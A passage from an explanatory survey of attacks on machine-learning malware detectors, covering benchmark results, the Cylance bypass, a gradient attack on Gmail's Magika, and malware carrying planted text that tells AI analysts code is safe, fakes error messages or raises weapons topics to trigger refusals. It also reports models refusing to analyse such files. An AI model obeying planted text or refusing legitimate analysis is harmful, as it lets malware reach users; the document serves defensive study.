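| BBDnn (first 100 KB) | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| BBDnn, certifiable, fixed chunks | 0.96 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| MalConv (first 2 MB) | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.18 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| NGramConv (first 500 KB) | 0.98 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.66 |
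| ResNet18 (file as a picture) | 0.97 | 0.52 | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.61 |
| BBDnn, certifiable, random deletion | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.05 | 0.56 |
| MalConv, certifiable, random deletion | 0.96 | 0.53 | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.46 |

The first column shows no advantage for the trees over MalConv. The other columns clearly favor the trees, except for speed, where the trees take about 0.14 seconds per file and MalConv about 0.02. ResNet18 failed even against the two weaker attacks, rewritten headers and inserted content. It arranges a file's bytes in rows, like an image, which places unrelated bytes next to each other.

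The 0.99 at deployment was measured under favourable conditions. Anderson and Roth had called their dataset relatively "easy" because they labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus engines flagged it on VirusTotal, a service that scans uploaded files with many such engines, and benign only if none did. They had also kept the last two months of files for testing, whereas EXE-Bench splits its files randomly, so a model can train on files from the same months as the test files. A false alarm rate of 1% would also be intolerable, since it would mean 200 false alarms on a computer with 20,000 harmless programs. At 0.1%, the trees were still nearly perfect, and no other model matched them.

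The robustness score averages over the number of changed bytes, so a score of 0.80 doesn't mean that an attacker fails four times out of five. Some attacks added several megabytes. If the largest change were 10 megabytes, everything below 100 kilobytes would account for only 1% of the score. A detector could therefore fail badly against small edits and still score well overall. MiniMal's success rate instead measures whether the attacker ends up with at least one version that passes.

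BBDnn's score needs similar care. The network reads only the first 100 kilobytes, so much of what GAMMA adds lies beyond the part that it examines. Ponte and colleagues acknowledge this advantage, and an attack designed for that network would concentrate its changes near the start of the file. (Reading so little also gives an attacker an obvious place to put malicious code.)

Ponte and colleagues conclude that features chosen by experts still work better than learning from raw bytes. Their figures support this for the detectors they compared, but only one of the 30 used such features, and it was also the only one built from trees, so the benchmark cannot separate the effect of the features from that of the trees. The benchmark also left out transformers, which need more graphics memory for training. Earlier work that Ponte and colleagues cite found transformers about as accurate as the convolutional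 networks, with inference times about 570% higher than MalConv's.

### Why certifiable models ranked low

The certifiable models classify many altered or partial copies of a file and take a majority vote. This can guarantee that a small enough change to the file does not affect the result. Most ranked in the lower part of the table, and the methods that randomly delete or blank out bytes did worst.

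Much of that is due to speed. The randomised methods classify each file 100 times, and the version of BBDnn with random deletion took about three seconds per file. It ranked 22nd overall but would have ranked fourth without the speed metric. Three seconds per file may not matter for overnight scans on a server, but it probably would to a laptop user waiting for a program to open. The methods that divide a file into fixed chunks are fast because each chunk is small.

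Voting is also vulnerable when a detector judges pieces of a file separately, because an attacker can add enough harmless content to fill many pieces, each of which then counts as a vote for "benign". Ponte and colleagues suggest that this is why BBDnn scored 0.79 without certification but only 0.52 to 0.58 with the faster chunk methods. These results do not contradict the guarantees, which cover changes only up to a stated size, because GAMMA can add megabytes. The researchers did not measure how many files each guarantee covered, because the random-deletion method alone would have needed about 4,000 altered copies of every sample.

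These robustness scores are probably too high because the certifiable models were tested only against transfer attacks, which are usually weaker than direct ones. Direct attacks would have taken too much computing time. The apparent improvements are also hard to interpret. NGramConv's score rose from 0.06 to 0.15 with one chunk method, but only the original network was tested against a direct attack.

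### Adding imports

The three attacks in EXE-Bench did not change the import list, though more than half of the EMBER vector depends on it. In *Learning to Look Benign*, Dautartas, Kurasova and colleagues (2026) attacked only that list. They collected 3,799 Windows programs, 678 of them malicious, and recorded which of 2,713 functions each one imported. The benign programs fell into five groups: office, development, multimedia, security and administration tools. The researchers then trained a detector that combines random forests, another tree method, with logistic regression.

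The attacker knew the features and had similar training data, but did not know the detector's parameters. For each malicious program, a second classifier picked the benign group that the program most resembled. A generator network, which could add imports but not remove them, then ranked the missing imports by how much they would help the program pass as a member of that group. Random forests provide no gradient for training the generator, so the researchers first trained a neural network to imitate the detector.

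| Imports added | Malware caught: generator's choice | Malware caught: group's most common imports | Malware caught: random imports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87% | 87% | 87% |
| 5 | 75% | 84% | 87% |
| 10 | 59% | 77% | 87% |
| 20 | 30% | 69% | 87% |
| 50 | 5% | 50% | 85% |

Adding 20 imports cut recall, the share of malware caught, from 87.5% to 30%. Random additions had almost no effect, so the result depends on which functions the attacker chooses. Of the programs that evaded detection with 20 added imports, 99% landed in the intended group. The results varied between the 20 repetitions, with a standard deviation of 18 percentage points at 20 imports. Each repetition tested only about 100 malicious programs.

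This detector is an easier target than a commercial one. It examined only imports and missed an eighth of the malware before any attack. A detector with the full EMBER features would also use the code's size, the sections and the text, but Dautartas and colleagues did not test one.

To check whether the idea carries over to real files, researchers altered ten malicious programs and submitted the originals and the new versions to VirusTotal. The altered files had 50 added imports, not 20. On average, the number of engines that flagged a file fell from 48.7 to 22.3, out of about 71. The average reduction per file was 54.5%, with a range of 31.4% to 75%. At least 12 engines still flagged each altered file.

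The researchers take the drop as confirmation that import patterns contribute to commercial verdicts. They may well be right, but the test lacked a control. Changing the import list of a finished program also required new sections, and any edit to a file can defeat a signature that matches its exact contents. Altering ten more files in the same way, but with 50 random imports, would have shown how much of the drop came from the choice of functions. An engine's result on VirusTotal also differs from protection on a working computer, where several kinds of analysis can be combined, as *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* (2026) discusses.

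### Drift without an attack on the model

A detector can also get worse when nobody is attacking it, because the files people download come to differ from those in its training set. Programmers adopt new compilers and libraries, and criminals release new families of malware. Researchers call this *concept drift*. Benign programs change too, so drift can cause false alarms as well as missed malware.

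In deliberate evasion, an attacker searches for changes that fool a particular model or a substitute for it. Drift doesn't require such a search, and a new malware family may look unfamiliar to a detector that its developers have never heard of. The two are hard to separate in practice, since criminals who repeatedly change their programs to get past antivirus software also change the general population of malware.

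EXE-Bench shows that a classifier's robustness to altered programs is a poor predictor of its performance over time. NGramConv had the second-best score over time, 0.70, but a robustness score of only 0.06. The version of BBDnn that randomly blanks out bytes ranked third for robustness, at 0.62, but scored only 0.52 over time. The EMBER trees scored highest on both measures, perhaps because they use headers and imports, which change more slowly than code and are harder to alter by adding data.

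The scores over time probably reflect other differences as well as drift. The later programs came from a separate collection, Speakeasy, so part of the fall from 0.99 to 0.78 may be due to the source of the files rather than their age. The dates came from the programs' own timestamps, which malware authors can forge. About 43% of the dated programs are from the first four months of 2022, so that period weighs heavily in the results. The six best models' scores also fluctuated from period to period instead of declining steadily. Ponte and colleagues did not use newer data such as *EMBER2024* (2025).

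Regular retraining is the usual remedy for drift, provided the new files are labelled correctly. The trees train in four minutes once the features of about 600,000 programs are on disk, whereas MalConv takes almost 20 hours. Retraining may also stop evasive files that analysts have caught and labelled, but an attacker who can still query the detector can run the same search against the new model.

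## Attacks on complete antivirus products

In most antivirus products, a static classifier is one of several checks that run in sequence. Vendors keep the details secret, but their public documents describe roughly the same sequence, starting with the check that takes the least computation.

### Signatures, static model, dynamic model

The product first compares the file with its *signatures*, byte patterns that analysts have taken from known malware, and blocks the file if any match. It may also have an *allowlist* of hashes of known harmless programs, such as the files that come with Windows, and it lets those through immediately. Both checks take hundredths of a second, but they are of little use for a file that nobody has seen before.

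An antivirus product first runs unfamiliar files through a static model, which estimates the probability that each file is malicious. If the estimate is inconclusive, a dynamic model classifies the file using a report of the program's behaviour, often recorded in an emulator that imitates Windows. This takes several seconds per file. It can also miss malware, because some malware delays its malicious behaviour when it detects a test environment and the product cannot wait indefinitely.

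With a single decision threshold, the static model can only block files. Every file it doesn't block goes on to the slow stage, including nearly all the harmless ones. Two thresholds avoid this. The designer picks a small number δ, which gives three possible outcomes:

- If p ≤ δ, the product accepts the file as harmless.
- If p ≥ 1 − δ, it blocks the file.
- If p lies in between, the file goes to dynamic analysis.

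With δ at 0.01, for example, the static model decides alone whenever it is at least 99% sure either way.

### Thirty-seven versions of one chain

*Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System* tests how well such a chain resists attack. The researchers could not inspect the internals of a commercial product, so they built their own chain, OBELISK, from public components. It combines 236 signatures, a static boosted-tree model that uses EMBER features, and Nebula, a transformer that analyzes emulator reports.

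They compared a standard version, which uses a single threshold in the static stage, with 36 others that combine 12 values of δ, from 0.0001 to about 0.037, with three ways of training the models. The method that uses the least data trains each model only on files that the earlier stages left undecided, which cut the dynamic model's training set from 67,611 reports to as few as 3,373.

Before any attack, the lean version that was fastest to train still caught about 96% of malware, with a false alarm rate of about 1%. The standard version needed more than 100 hours of training and took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others. Emulation alone takes about eight seconds, and only about half of the test files were harmless. On an ordinary computer, nearly every file is harmless, so the average would be closer to eight seconds unless the allowlist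 covered most of them.

The researchers then altered 700 malicious programs, 100 from each of seven families, by adding bytes to the end or inserting sections from harmless software. They modelled four attackers. The first knew nothing about OBELISK and worked against a public model, the second used the public model but knew the signatures, the third knew the static model, and the fourth knew both the signatures and the static model. None knew the thresholds. An attack counted as successful if at least one altered version of a program got through the whole chain.

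In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by the two attackers who ignored them, but only about 25% when the attacker knew the signatures and avoided triggering them. Some of the material borrowed from harmless software matched a signature, so an attacker who could check for this left it out. The 25% still stopped were probably malware whose own code matches a signature, which an attack that only adds content cannot hide. Before any attack, signatures caught about 13% of all test files, or a little over a quarter of the malicious ones.

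Vendors have good reason to keep their signatures secret, but many products store them on the customer's computer, where an attacker can extract them.

### Why a wide benign region helps the attacker

The standard version was the most robust against almost every attacker, though it tied with other versions against the attacker who knew only the static model. In the standard version, the static model cannot accept a file by itself, so an altered program has to fool the dynamic model too.

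Suppose that an attack leaves 60% of the altered files with static scores at or below δ, 30% between the two thresholds and 10% above the upper one, and that the dynamic model catches half of the files it checks. The 60% get through immediately, as does half of the 30%, for a total of 75%. If the static model could not accept files, the 60% would also go to the dynamic model, and only 45% of all the altered files would get through. Raising δ makes evasion easier, because the attacker doesn't have to lower the static score as far to skip the dynamic model.

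The dynamic model was the system's last defence. In the version with the largest δ, it stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it, because this version saved resources by training it on the fewest reports.

Versions with two thresholds were safest at intermediate values of δ, around 0.003 to 0.005, rather than at the smallest value. This is probably because δ sets both thresholds. When δ is 0.0001, a file that the static model scores as 99.9% likely to be malware still goes to the dynamic model, which is less accurate on its own and may let it pass.

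Even a failed attack makes more work for the defender's system, because added content makes files slower to analyse and a file that gets past the early stages triggers emulation. The researchers plan to study whether an attacker could overload a system this way. Where dynamic analysis runs in the cloud, a program that evades the local stages may also have time to do damage before the result comes back.

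All 37 versions are probably less robust than measured. The researchers found no stable public tools for attacking the dynamic model directly, so they did not do so, and a search that queried the whole chain would have had to wait for the emulator at every step. A vendor with more signatures and data might also do better than OBELISK, so the comparison between designs is more useful than any single detection rate.

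### The Cylance bypass

Cylance sold an antivirus product that relied mainly on a neural network, which the company promoted as superior to older methods. In July 2019 the Sydney security firm Skylight Cyber showed that text from a computer game could make the network accept malware. *Cylance, I Kill You!* (2019) describes how the firm found the weakness.

The network used about 7,000 features and gave each file a score from −1,000 (malicious) to +1,000 (harmless). It ran on the customer's computer, so Skylight could study the software and score as many files as it liked. The researchers also found a list of exceptions that could override the network's score if a file closely resembled certain known programs.

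Skylight considered disguising malware as one of the listed programs, but gave up because the comparison used thousands of features, some of them very hard to change. But one entry on the list had the name of a popular online game. The researchers guessed that Cylance had once wrongly flagged the game as malware, added an exception and later retrained the network to recognise it as harmless. If so, the network might rate any file containing the same text as the game as safer than it was.

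The text worked, whether or not that history is right. Adding it to a slightly modified copy of Mimikatz, a tool for stealing Windows passwords, raised the score from −852 to 999. The method worked on all ten programs in a published list of the most common malware for May 2019. In a larger test, 340 of 384 malicious files (88.54%) passed as harmless. Skylight also ran altered programs on machines protected by Cylance, and nothing blocked them.

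Cylance's own tests gave a lower success rate of 50%, according to the CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019). Even that rate fits poorly with the company's public statement that the model reached a wrong conclusion "in limited circumstances", quoted in TechBeacon's *When machine learning is hacked*.

Skylight had not warned Cylance before publishing, a decision that Loeb (2019) criticised in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*. Cylance released a patch three days later. The patch added checks for tampering, changed the model to detect when some features carried too much weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. Cylance said it had fully fixed the flaw. The CERT Coordination Center expected that attackers could still bypass the model by manipulating the remaining features,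 and in September Skylight reported that the bypass still worked on the home edition. Cylance told Skylight that it had fixed the business edition, but Skylight could not check this.

The case shows a risk of building exceptions into a learned model. An allowlist of hashes accepts only exact copies of approved files, but a network that has learned to associate some text with harmless software will also rate malware containing that text as safer. Cylance's separate exception list was harder to exploit because it compared whole files, but Skylight learned from it where to look for a bias in the network. The CERT Coordination Center advised developers to keep using signatures and rules alongside machine learning.

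### Do real attackers compute gradients?

Skylight's researchers said that they were not AI experts, and they never computed a gradient. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argue in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* that attacks on deployed systems usually work this way. An attacker who wants to deliver spam or steal a password will take the easiest route, and won't optimise a logo's pixels if blurring it is enough.

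They also argue that research often tests a single model, although attackers face a whole system. Facebook's defence against spam, for example, checks for automated behaviour, fake or stolen accounts and unusual activity before any model classifies the content of a post. The check for automation makes it hard to send the thousands of queries that many black-box attacks need. Spammers usually can't tell which layer blocked them, so they don't know what to change.

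The researchers looked for evidence from a working detector at a security company that uses image classifiers to recognise *phishing* pages, which imitate real websites to steal passwords. In July 2022 the system analysed hundreds of thousands of inputs imitating or showing the 40 most targeted sites, and sent the 9,174 it could not classify with confidence to human analysts. Two of the researchers looked through 4,600 of these until they had found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The others looked unlike anything in the training data, for instance because a company had a new logo.

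The 100 pages used simple tricks, often several at once. Of these, 25 changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 used cropped images. Others left out the name or the logo. Phishers have used such methods for decades to stop software from reading text in images. Apruzzese and colleagues found no sign that the attackers had used gradients.

This is good evidence that simple tricks can confuse a commercial detector, but weaker evidence that nobody uses gradients. The researchers examined only pages the detector was uncertain about. A well-optimised page would make the detector confidently wrong, so the analysts would never see it. The researchers also chose the 100 pages by eye, which could miss changes too small to see. They acknowledge that they cannot be certain how the attackers made the pages. In the slides for a 2023 talk, Apruzzese and colleagues wrote "We cannot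 prove it (yet)" in answer to the question of whether real attackers compute gradients.

Later papers have overstated the findings in opposite directions. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) cites them as evidence that real attackers are turning to adversarial machine learning. It says that more than 9,000 phishing sites "evaded" the detector, although the detector had only been uncertain about them. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) uses the same work to argue that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors.

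In a 2021 phishing competition, contestants had six weeks to alter ten web pages so that seven detectors would accept them. The organisers ranked successful teams by how few queries they had made. Four teams got every page past every detector. The winners made only 320 queries by using their detailed knowledge of web pages, but took the full six weeks. A contestant working alone finished on day 12 and came third with 608 queries. The fourth team made 9,982 queries, probably with a largely automated method that took little human work.

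Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the number of queries is a poor measure of the effort an attack takes, because it leaves out time and expertise. The contest is limited evidence of what criminals would choose, because its ranking penalised queries. The winning team had planned to build a copy of the detectors and attack that, but changed its mind because of the penalty. A criminal facing a detector with no query limit might have built the copy.

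### What practitioners and case records add

Security practitioners have mostly sided with Apruzzese and colleagues. Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the antivirus company Sophos, said in 2022 that the expensive part is building a tool that produces varied attacks with no common trace for defenders to detect, not computing an adversarial example. He also asked why a company should prioritize this threat when so many common attacks already get past detection.

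Surveys support the same conclusion, but they measure defenders' worries, which may be misplaced. In a 2020 survey of 28 companies, most participants did not know how to respond to questions about adversarial machine learning, and they worried mainly about poisoning. An interview study published in 2022 concluded that most developers did not understand the subject well enough to secure their systems, so their lack of concern is weak evidence that the threat is small.

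In August 2022, Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports. Only two matched "evasion" and six matched "adversarial machine learning". Such a search would miss attacks that nobody noticed, and a company that finds malware on its network may never learn how the attacker got it past the scanner.

The Cylance bypass is a case in ATLAS, a public catalogue in which MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, breaks attacks on AI systems into steps. PromptRiskDB's *Bypassing Cylance's AI Malware Detection*, a copy of the ATLAS record, lists six steps and classifies the case as an "exercise" because researchers carried it out. AVID's *Bypassing Cylance’s AI Malware Detection* (2023), an entry in the AI Vulnerability Database, draws on the same record and files the case under "adversarial example". Someone counting entries across databases could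 therefore mistake this one test for two attacks by criminals. The record shows that a product on sale could fail, not only a laboratory model.

### A gradient attack on Gmail

In *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues at Google (2025) attacked Magika, a neural network that helps Gmail identify attachment types. Gmail uses the result to choose a specialised scanner, such as one for PDF files. If Magika misidentifies a malicious PDF, Gmail may send it to a scanner that isn't designed for PDFs, so the attacker doesn't have to evade the PDF scanner.

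Google had published Magika, the same model Gmail was running, so the researchers could compute its gradients exactly. Magika reads only 1,536 bytes of each file, taken from its beginning, middle and end. Changing at most 13 of these bytes made it misidentify 90% of files in seven common formats, and changing more made it misidentify all of them. The researchers edited only parts such as comments and names, so the files still worked.

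They then sent one altered malicious PDF through Gmail to another of their own accounts, and it arrived. The conditions favoured the attack, because the researchers had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to disguise the file's type from simpler checks. One delivery is not enough to estimate the success rate of the whole chain, but it shows that a gradient attack on one component can help get malware through a working service.

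Nasr and colleagues agree that there are very few known cases of criminals using gradients and that other methods are usually easier, but they argue that the effort each method takes depends on the system. Hiding malicious behaviour from a specialised scanner takes skill and time, while misleading a published network takes a standard algorithm and a few bytes. The same could apply to any product that puts its model on the customer's computer, as Cylance's did.

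Using a different model in production gives limited protection. When the researchers attacked a copy trained from a different random starting point and transferred the result to the production model, changing 10 bytes worked in 35% of cases, compared with about 90% for a direct attack. Training several copies and attacking them together restored much of the lost success rate. The researchers therefore developed a stronger defence, which Google has deployed in Gmail. Against the defended model, even an attacker with ample resources who changed 50 bytes succeeded only 20% of the time.

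## Text planted in malware to mislead language-model analysts

Some security teams have added a *language model*, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, to their layered detection chain. They give it suspicious code and ask what the code does. Malware authors have responded by putting text in their programs to mislead the model.

### Why analysts use language models

Working out what an unknown program does is slow and repetitive. The analyst often has only machine code, or source code that its author has scrambled. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes tools that can explain a program in seconds, and newer ones in which a model analyzes the program step by step, sometimes with permission to run commands on the analyst's computer.

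Models also help where fixed rules struggle. Attackers commonly hide malicious code in a huge encoded string, which the program decodes and immediately runs. Cohen (2026) points out in *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away*, a report from the software security company JFrog, that a model can often recognise this construction as suspicious even when it can't decode the string.

### Instructions and file in one text

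A typical scanner starts with the developer's instructions to act as a malware analyst and judge the file that follows. It then adds the file's contents, or whatever readable text it can extract from them. The model computes its answer from the instructions and the file text together.

Developers can mark where the file begins, and they train models to give the developer's instructions priority. But models only learn to follow these marks, and nothing in the computation enforces them, so a sentence in the file can influence the answer much as a real instruction would. Planting such a sentence is called *prompt injection*. *GuardBreaker* (2026), from the Slovak antivirus company ESET, describes the lack of a dependable boundary between trusted instructions and untrusted content as an architectural weakness of today's models.

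Cohen compares prompt injection to SQL injection, in which a database runs a command that someone has typed into a form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the data to the database separately, but a language model has no separate input for data.

The attacker doesn't need to compute gradients or query the model. Comments and unused strings don't affect what a program does, so the attacker can add text to either in about a minute without breaking the malware.

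Attackers have planted text with four aims. The oldest is to have the file reported as harmless, either by stating that it is or by instructing the model to say so. The second is to provoke a refusal by raising a subject that models decline to discuss, such as building weapons. The third is to make the model abort the analysis by imitating error messages. The fourth is to bury the malicious code in filler. ESET cites a package whose main file repeated one stock phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to fill the model's *context window*, the amount of text it can process at once. The last three can work even if the model never labels the malicious code safe, as long as the scanner passes files whose analysis is missing or incomplete.

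### Skynet and an npm package

In early June 2025, an anonymous user uploaded a Windows program called Skynet to VirusTotal. It contained a string written to make any model that read it drop its instructions, take on an unrelated task and report that it had found no malware. Check Point Research gave the code to OpenAI's o3 and GPT-4.1, and both ignored the string and continued the analysis.

Skynet looked like a prototype. It prepared resources it never used and printed stolen data on the screen instead of sending it anywhere. Check Point Research could only guess why the author had included the text, and thought a successful attack would need much better writing. Two failures with one clumsy text are little evidence of how other texts would perform, or of how the models that scanners use now would respond.

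The next case was a package on npm, a public registry from which programmers download JavaScript packages. It posed as an add-on for ESLint, a popular tool for checking code, but collected passwords and access keys from the programmer's computer and sent them to the attacker. Koi Security, which sells a scanner for such packages, found an unused string in it assuring the reader that the code was legitimate. The company says it doesn't know whether the string has ever fooled a security tool.

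The attacker had already evaded the vulnerability databases with a much simpler trick, which was to keep publishing new versions of the package. An open-source security project had flagged version 1.1.6 as malicious in February 2024, but the databases listed only that version. None flagged version 1.2.1, in which Koi Security found the string. By December 2025 programmers and automated systems had downloaded the package 18,988 times, according to The Hacker News (2025), and npm still offered it.

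### Fake errors in macOS.Gaslight

*macOS.Gaslight* (2026), from the security company SentinelOne's research group SentinelLABS, describes a more elaborate attempt in a program that steals browser data and saved passwords from Macs and lets its operator control them remotely. SentinelLABS has high confidence that the program belongs to a group of Mac malware aligned with North Korea.

The program contains 38 fake system messages, about 3.5 kilobytes in total, that report problems such as an expired login, a full disk, a lack of memory and repeated failures. A model that investigates malware step by step receives its tools' results as text, including real error messages. It may therefore mistake the fake errors for real ones and stop, as if its session had broken down. The messages also copy the kind of markers that analysis software places around a sample, which makes it harder for the model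 to identify where the sample ends.

SentinelLABS reports no test of whether the messages work. It does report that none of VirusTotal's static engines detected the program on 23 June 2026, a month after it was uploaded there. This is weak evidence that the messages work, because they were written for language models and would hardly affect an engine that matches byte patterns.

### GuardBreaker and refusals

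In September 2026 ESET reported a script that the Russia-aligned group UAC-0099 had used to attack a target in Ukraine. The script downloads and installs MATCHBOIL, a malware downloader that only this group uses. A comment in the script asks for help with building a nuclear weapon. ESET named the technique GuardBreaker and thinks the comment was meant to make a language model analyzing the script refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

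The group seems to have thought its target might use such a model. In other recent attacks, its malware had checked for older analysis tools. Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* says that UAC-0099 usually targets transport and energy organisations and has passed victims on to Sandworm, a hacking group linked to Russian military intelligence. ESET's account shows that a serious attacker tried the technique, but it doesn't identify any scanner that the technique stopped.

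Cohen had tested a similar trick in June, using a sample of Shai-Hulud, a worm that spreads through npm packages. The file began with text made to look like a forbidden request about weapons. JFrog gave it to several models through chatbots, through APIs, in a coding agent and on a local computer. Anthropic's Claude refused in every set-up. Google's Gemini refused through its API, but its chatbot detected the malware. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a local copy of Qwen read the whole file and identified both the planted text and the malicious code.

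Some refusals came after the model had begun to describe the suspicious code. Cohen concludes that the models had understood the file and that a separate safety filter then replaced their analysis with a refusal. Such a filter checks the whole input, so the planted text would work anywhere in the file, though putting it first also stops tools that read from the top.

This is the clearest demonstration that planted text can keep a capable model from reporting malware. It involved only one file, and Cohen expects the results to change as vendors adjust their filters. Also, a refusal lets malware through only if the scanner counts it as a pass. Schneier on Security's *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis* (2026) quotes an analysis of similar spyware, according to which the danger lies mainly in weak pipelines that don't isolate the file as untrusted data. Cohen's results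 suggest that isolating it may not be enough, because a forbidden subject can trigger a filter even if the model doesn't treat the text as an instruction.

### Cloudflare's experiment with 100 scripts

In March 2026, Cloudflare, which runs websites and small programs for its customers, found scripts on its network that contained thousands of lines of notices addressed to AI systems, in several languages. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) describes the experiment that followed. Its researchers took 100 scripts they had confirmed as malicious or abusive, added different numbers of comments claiming that the code was safe, and asked seven models to judge the scripts, making 18,400 calls in all. Cloudflare doesn't name the models, which included cheap, fast ones and leading ones.

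| Scripts | Average share detected |
|---|---|
| No added comments | 67.3% |
| Added comments under 1% of the file | 53.3% |
| Added comments over 25% of the file | 99% |
| Files under 500 KB | near 100% |
| Files over 3 MB, with or without added comments | 12% to 18% |

Cloudflare concludes that a few comments nudge a model towards a harmless verdict, while a large number expose the attack. The second claim is plausible, since legitimate scripts rarely state a thousand times that they are safe. But grouping files by their percentage of comments does not separate the effect of the comments from that of file size. If 20 comments take up 4 kilobytes, they make up 0.4% of a one-megabyte file, but nearly 29% of a file that started with 10 kilobytes of code. The group with under 1% of comments must therefore contain most of the large files, which the models often missed anyway, and the group with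 over 25% must consist mostly of small ones. In one group of similarly sized files, adding 20 comments raised detection by 4.9 percentage points.

Results for individual models are better evidence that the comments can mislead. One of the cheaper models detected 90% of the scripts without added comments, but 67% with 20 comments added. A leading model's detection rate rose from 67% to 76% when the researchers added 1,000 comments. Another cheap model was 14 percentage points more likely to flag scripts with Russian comments, while Estonian comments made some models less likely to flag them.

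The low detection rate for large files is also hard to interpret, because it may have two causes. These scripts often include big libraries of ordinary code, and Cloudflare says that the models overlooked malicious lines among them even when the whole script fitted into the context window. But the largest script that any of the models could take in was 2.8 megabytes, so every file over 3 megabytes had to be shortened first, which may have removed the malicious lines from some of them. The malware escapes detection either way, but the two causes need different remedies. The scanner has to divide the file and check every part if shortening removed the lines, and has to give the model less harmless code around them if the model overlooked them.

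At 1,000 comments, some of the leading models returned garbled text or refused to answer. Cloudflare excluded malformed answers when it calculated detection by share of comments, so the 99% covers only usable verdicts. All 100 scripts were malicious or abusive, so the experiment also couldn't measure false alarms, and a model that flagged every file would have scored 100%.

### Attempts and proven bypasses

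Cisco's security research group, Talos, has collected 84 malware samples with planted text, from four families and dating from January 2025 to July 2026. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, reports that the best techniques steered the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. Planting the text is worthwhile at that rate because it takes only about a minute, but it is too unreliable for an attacker who needs one particular file to get through.

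The earliest of the four families, FRUITSHELL, is a short script that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. A comment at the top describes the script to AI systems as doing only harmless arithmetic. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the identical comment in nine other scripts from at least four attackers. The comment has spread, but copying it takes almost no effort, so its spread isn't evidence that it works.

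None of these cases documents planted text getting malware past a working defence and onto a victim's computer, though such a bypass could easily go unnoticed. The firm evidence comes from tests, where planted text has changed some models' verdicts and made others refuse.

Nearly all of it also comes from companies that sell protection against malware. Koi Security's report ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of its product. These companies gain customers when a threat looks new and serious, and they choose which samples and tests to publish. Several of their findings nevertheless make the threat look less serious. Check Point Research reported that the attack failed, and Fetterman calls its impact inconsistent. Those admissions are more convincing than the predictions of rapid growth that often accompany them.

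### Defences and their limits

Cohen and Fetterman both advise developers to treat everything in a sample as data. To do this, the scanner puts the file between markers and tells the model that nothing between them is an instruction. Attackers can imitate the markers, as Gaslight does. The scanner can prevent this by choosing new random markers for each file, which the attacker cannot copy in advance, but the text's claims may still influence the model. SentinelLABS therefore also advises developers to be ready to keep hostile content away from the model entirely.

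Cloudflare recommends removing comments before analysis. This would have worked against GuardBreaker, but Skynet and the npm package kept their text in strings, and a scanner that deleted all strings would often delete the malicious code too. Even removing all the planted text would only return the model to its normal performance, and Cloudflare's models missed about a third of the scripts that had no added comments.

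A scanner should never count a refusal, a garbled answer or an unfinished analysis as a pass. Cohen would send such files to static analysis, an isolated test environment or a person. This closes the gap that GuardBreaker was meant to exploit, but it creates more work. An attacker can provoke many refusals with little effort, and ESET warns that attackers could exploit the delay while files wait for human review. Trying a second model first would shorten the queue, since several models in JFrog's test read the file that Claude refused.

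The most important safeguard is not to let the model clear a file on its own. If planted text steers the model in 35% of cases and the other checks catch 90% of the same files, only 3.5% get past both. This assumes that the two fail independently, which is optimistic when one attacker has designed the file to evade both. The Shai-Hulud sample could be identified as suspicious without a language model, because a package described as containing only type definitions ran code during installation. ITmedia's *マルウェアに「核兵器の作り方を教えて」 AIによるコード解析を止めさせる新手口「GuardBreaker」* (2026), a Japanese report on ESET's findings, says that ESET also wants several models and human experts to check one another's conclusions.

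Planted text can also help defenders. Fetterman argues that it is always detectable because it must be in plain language for the model to read. Koi Security's scanner found the npm package this way. But a search for known phrases will miss new wording or other languages. Legitimate AI software also contains instructions to models, so a scanner that blocked every file with such instructions would raise false alarms.

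A planted instruction can do more than cause a wrong verdict when the model has permission to act. It could make the model run a command on the analyst's computer, and ESET warns that attackers could hijack a model's use of unpacking tools to run or spread the malware. An analyst can limit the damage by running the model and its tools on an isolated machine that holds no passwords and cannot reach the rest of the network.

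## Signs, road markings and laser signals that mislead robot perception

A robot's movements depend on sensor data, so someone who alters a road sign or aims a laser at a sensor can influence those movements without modifying the software. The false data must pass through several stages of processing before it affects the motors, and many attacks fail during those stages.

### From sensors to motors

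*SoK* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025), a survey of 121 papers on sensor attacks, describes the modular design that self-driving cars, wheeled robots and drones share. It includes perception models, a planner, a controller and localisation software, which works out the robot's position from satellite signals, maps and motion sensors. In a car, a tracker also links detections of the same object from frame to frame, and a prediction stage estimates where the object will go so that the planner can avoid it.

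A self-driving car has to determine which lane it is in, so it usually compares its sensor data with a detailed map. Smaller robots depend more on what they detect nearby. A drone also has to stay level. The PX4 flight controller makes corrections 400 times a second using inertial sensors, which measure rotation and acceleration. A false inertial reading can therefore affect the motors within milliseconds without passing through any learned model.

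### How a tracker filters out errors

Detectors often make brief mistakes, so a tracker waits for several frames to agree. It starts tracking an object only after H consecutive detections and drops it only after R consecutive misses. In Apollo, Baidu's self-driving software, H is 4 and R is 6, according to Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023), in *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*

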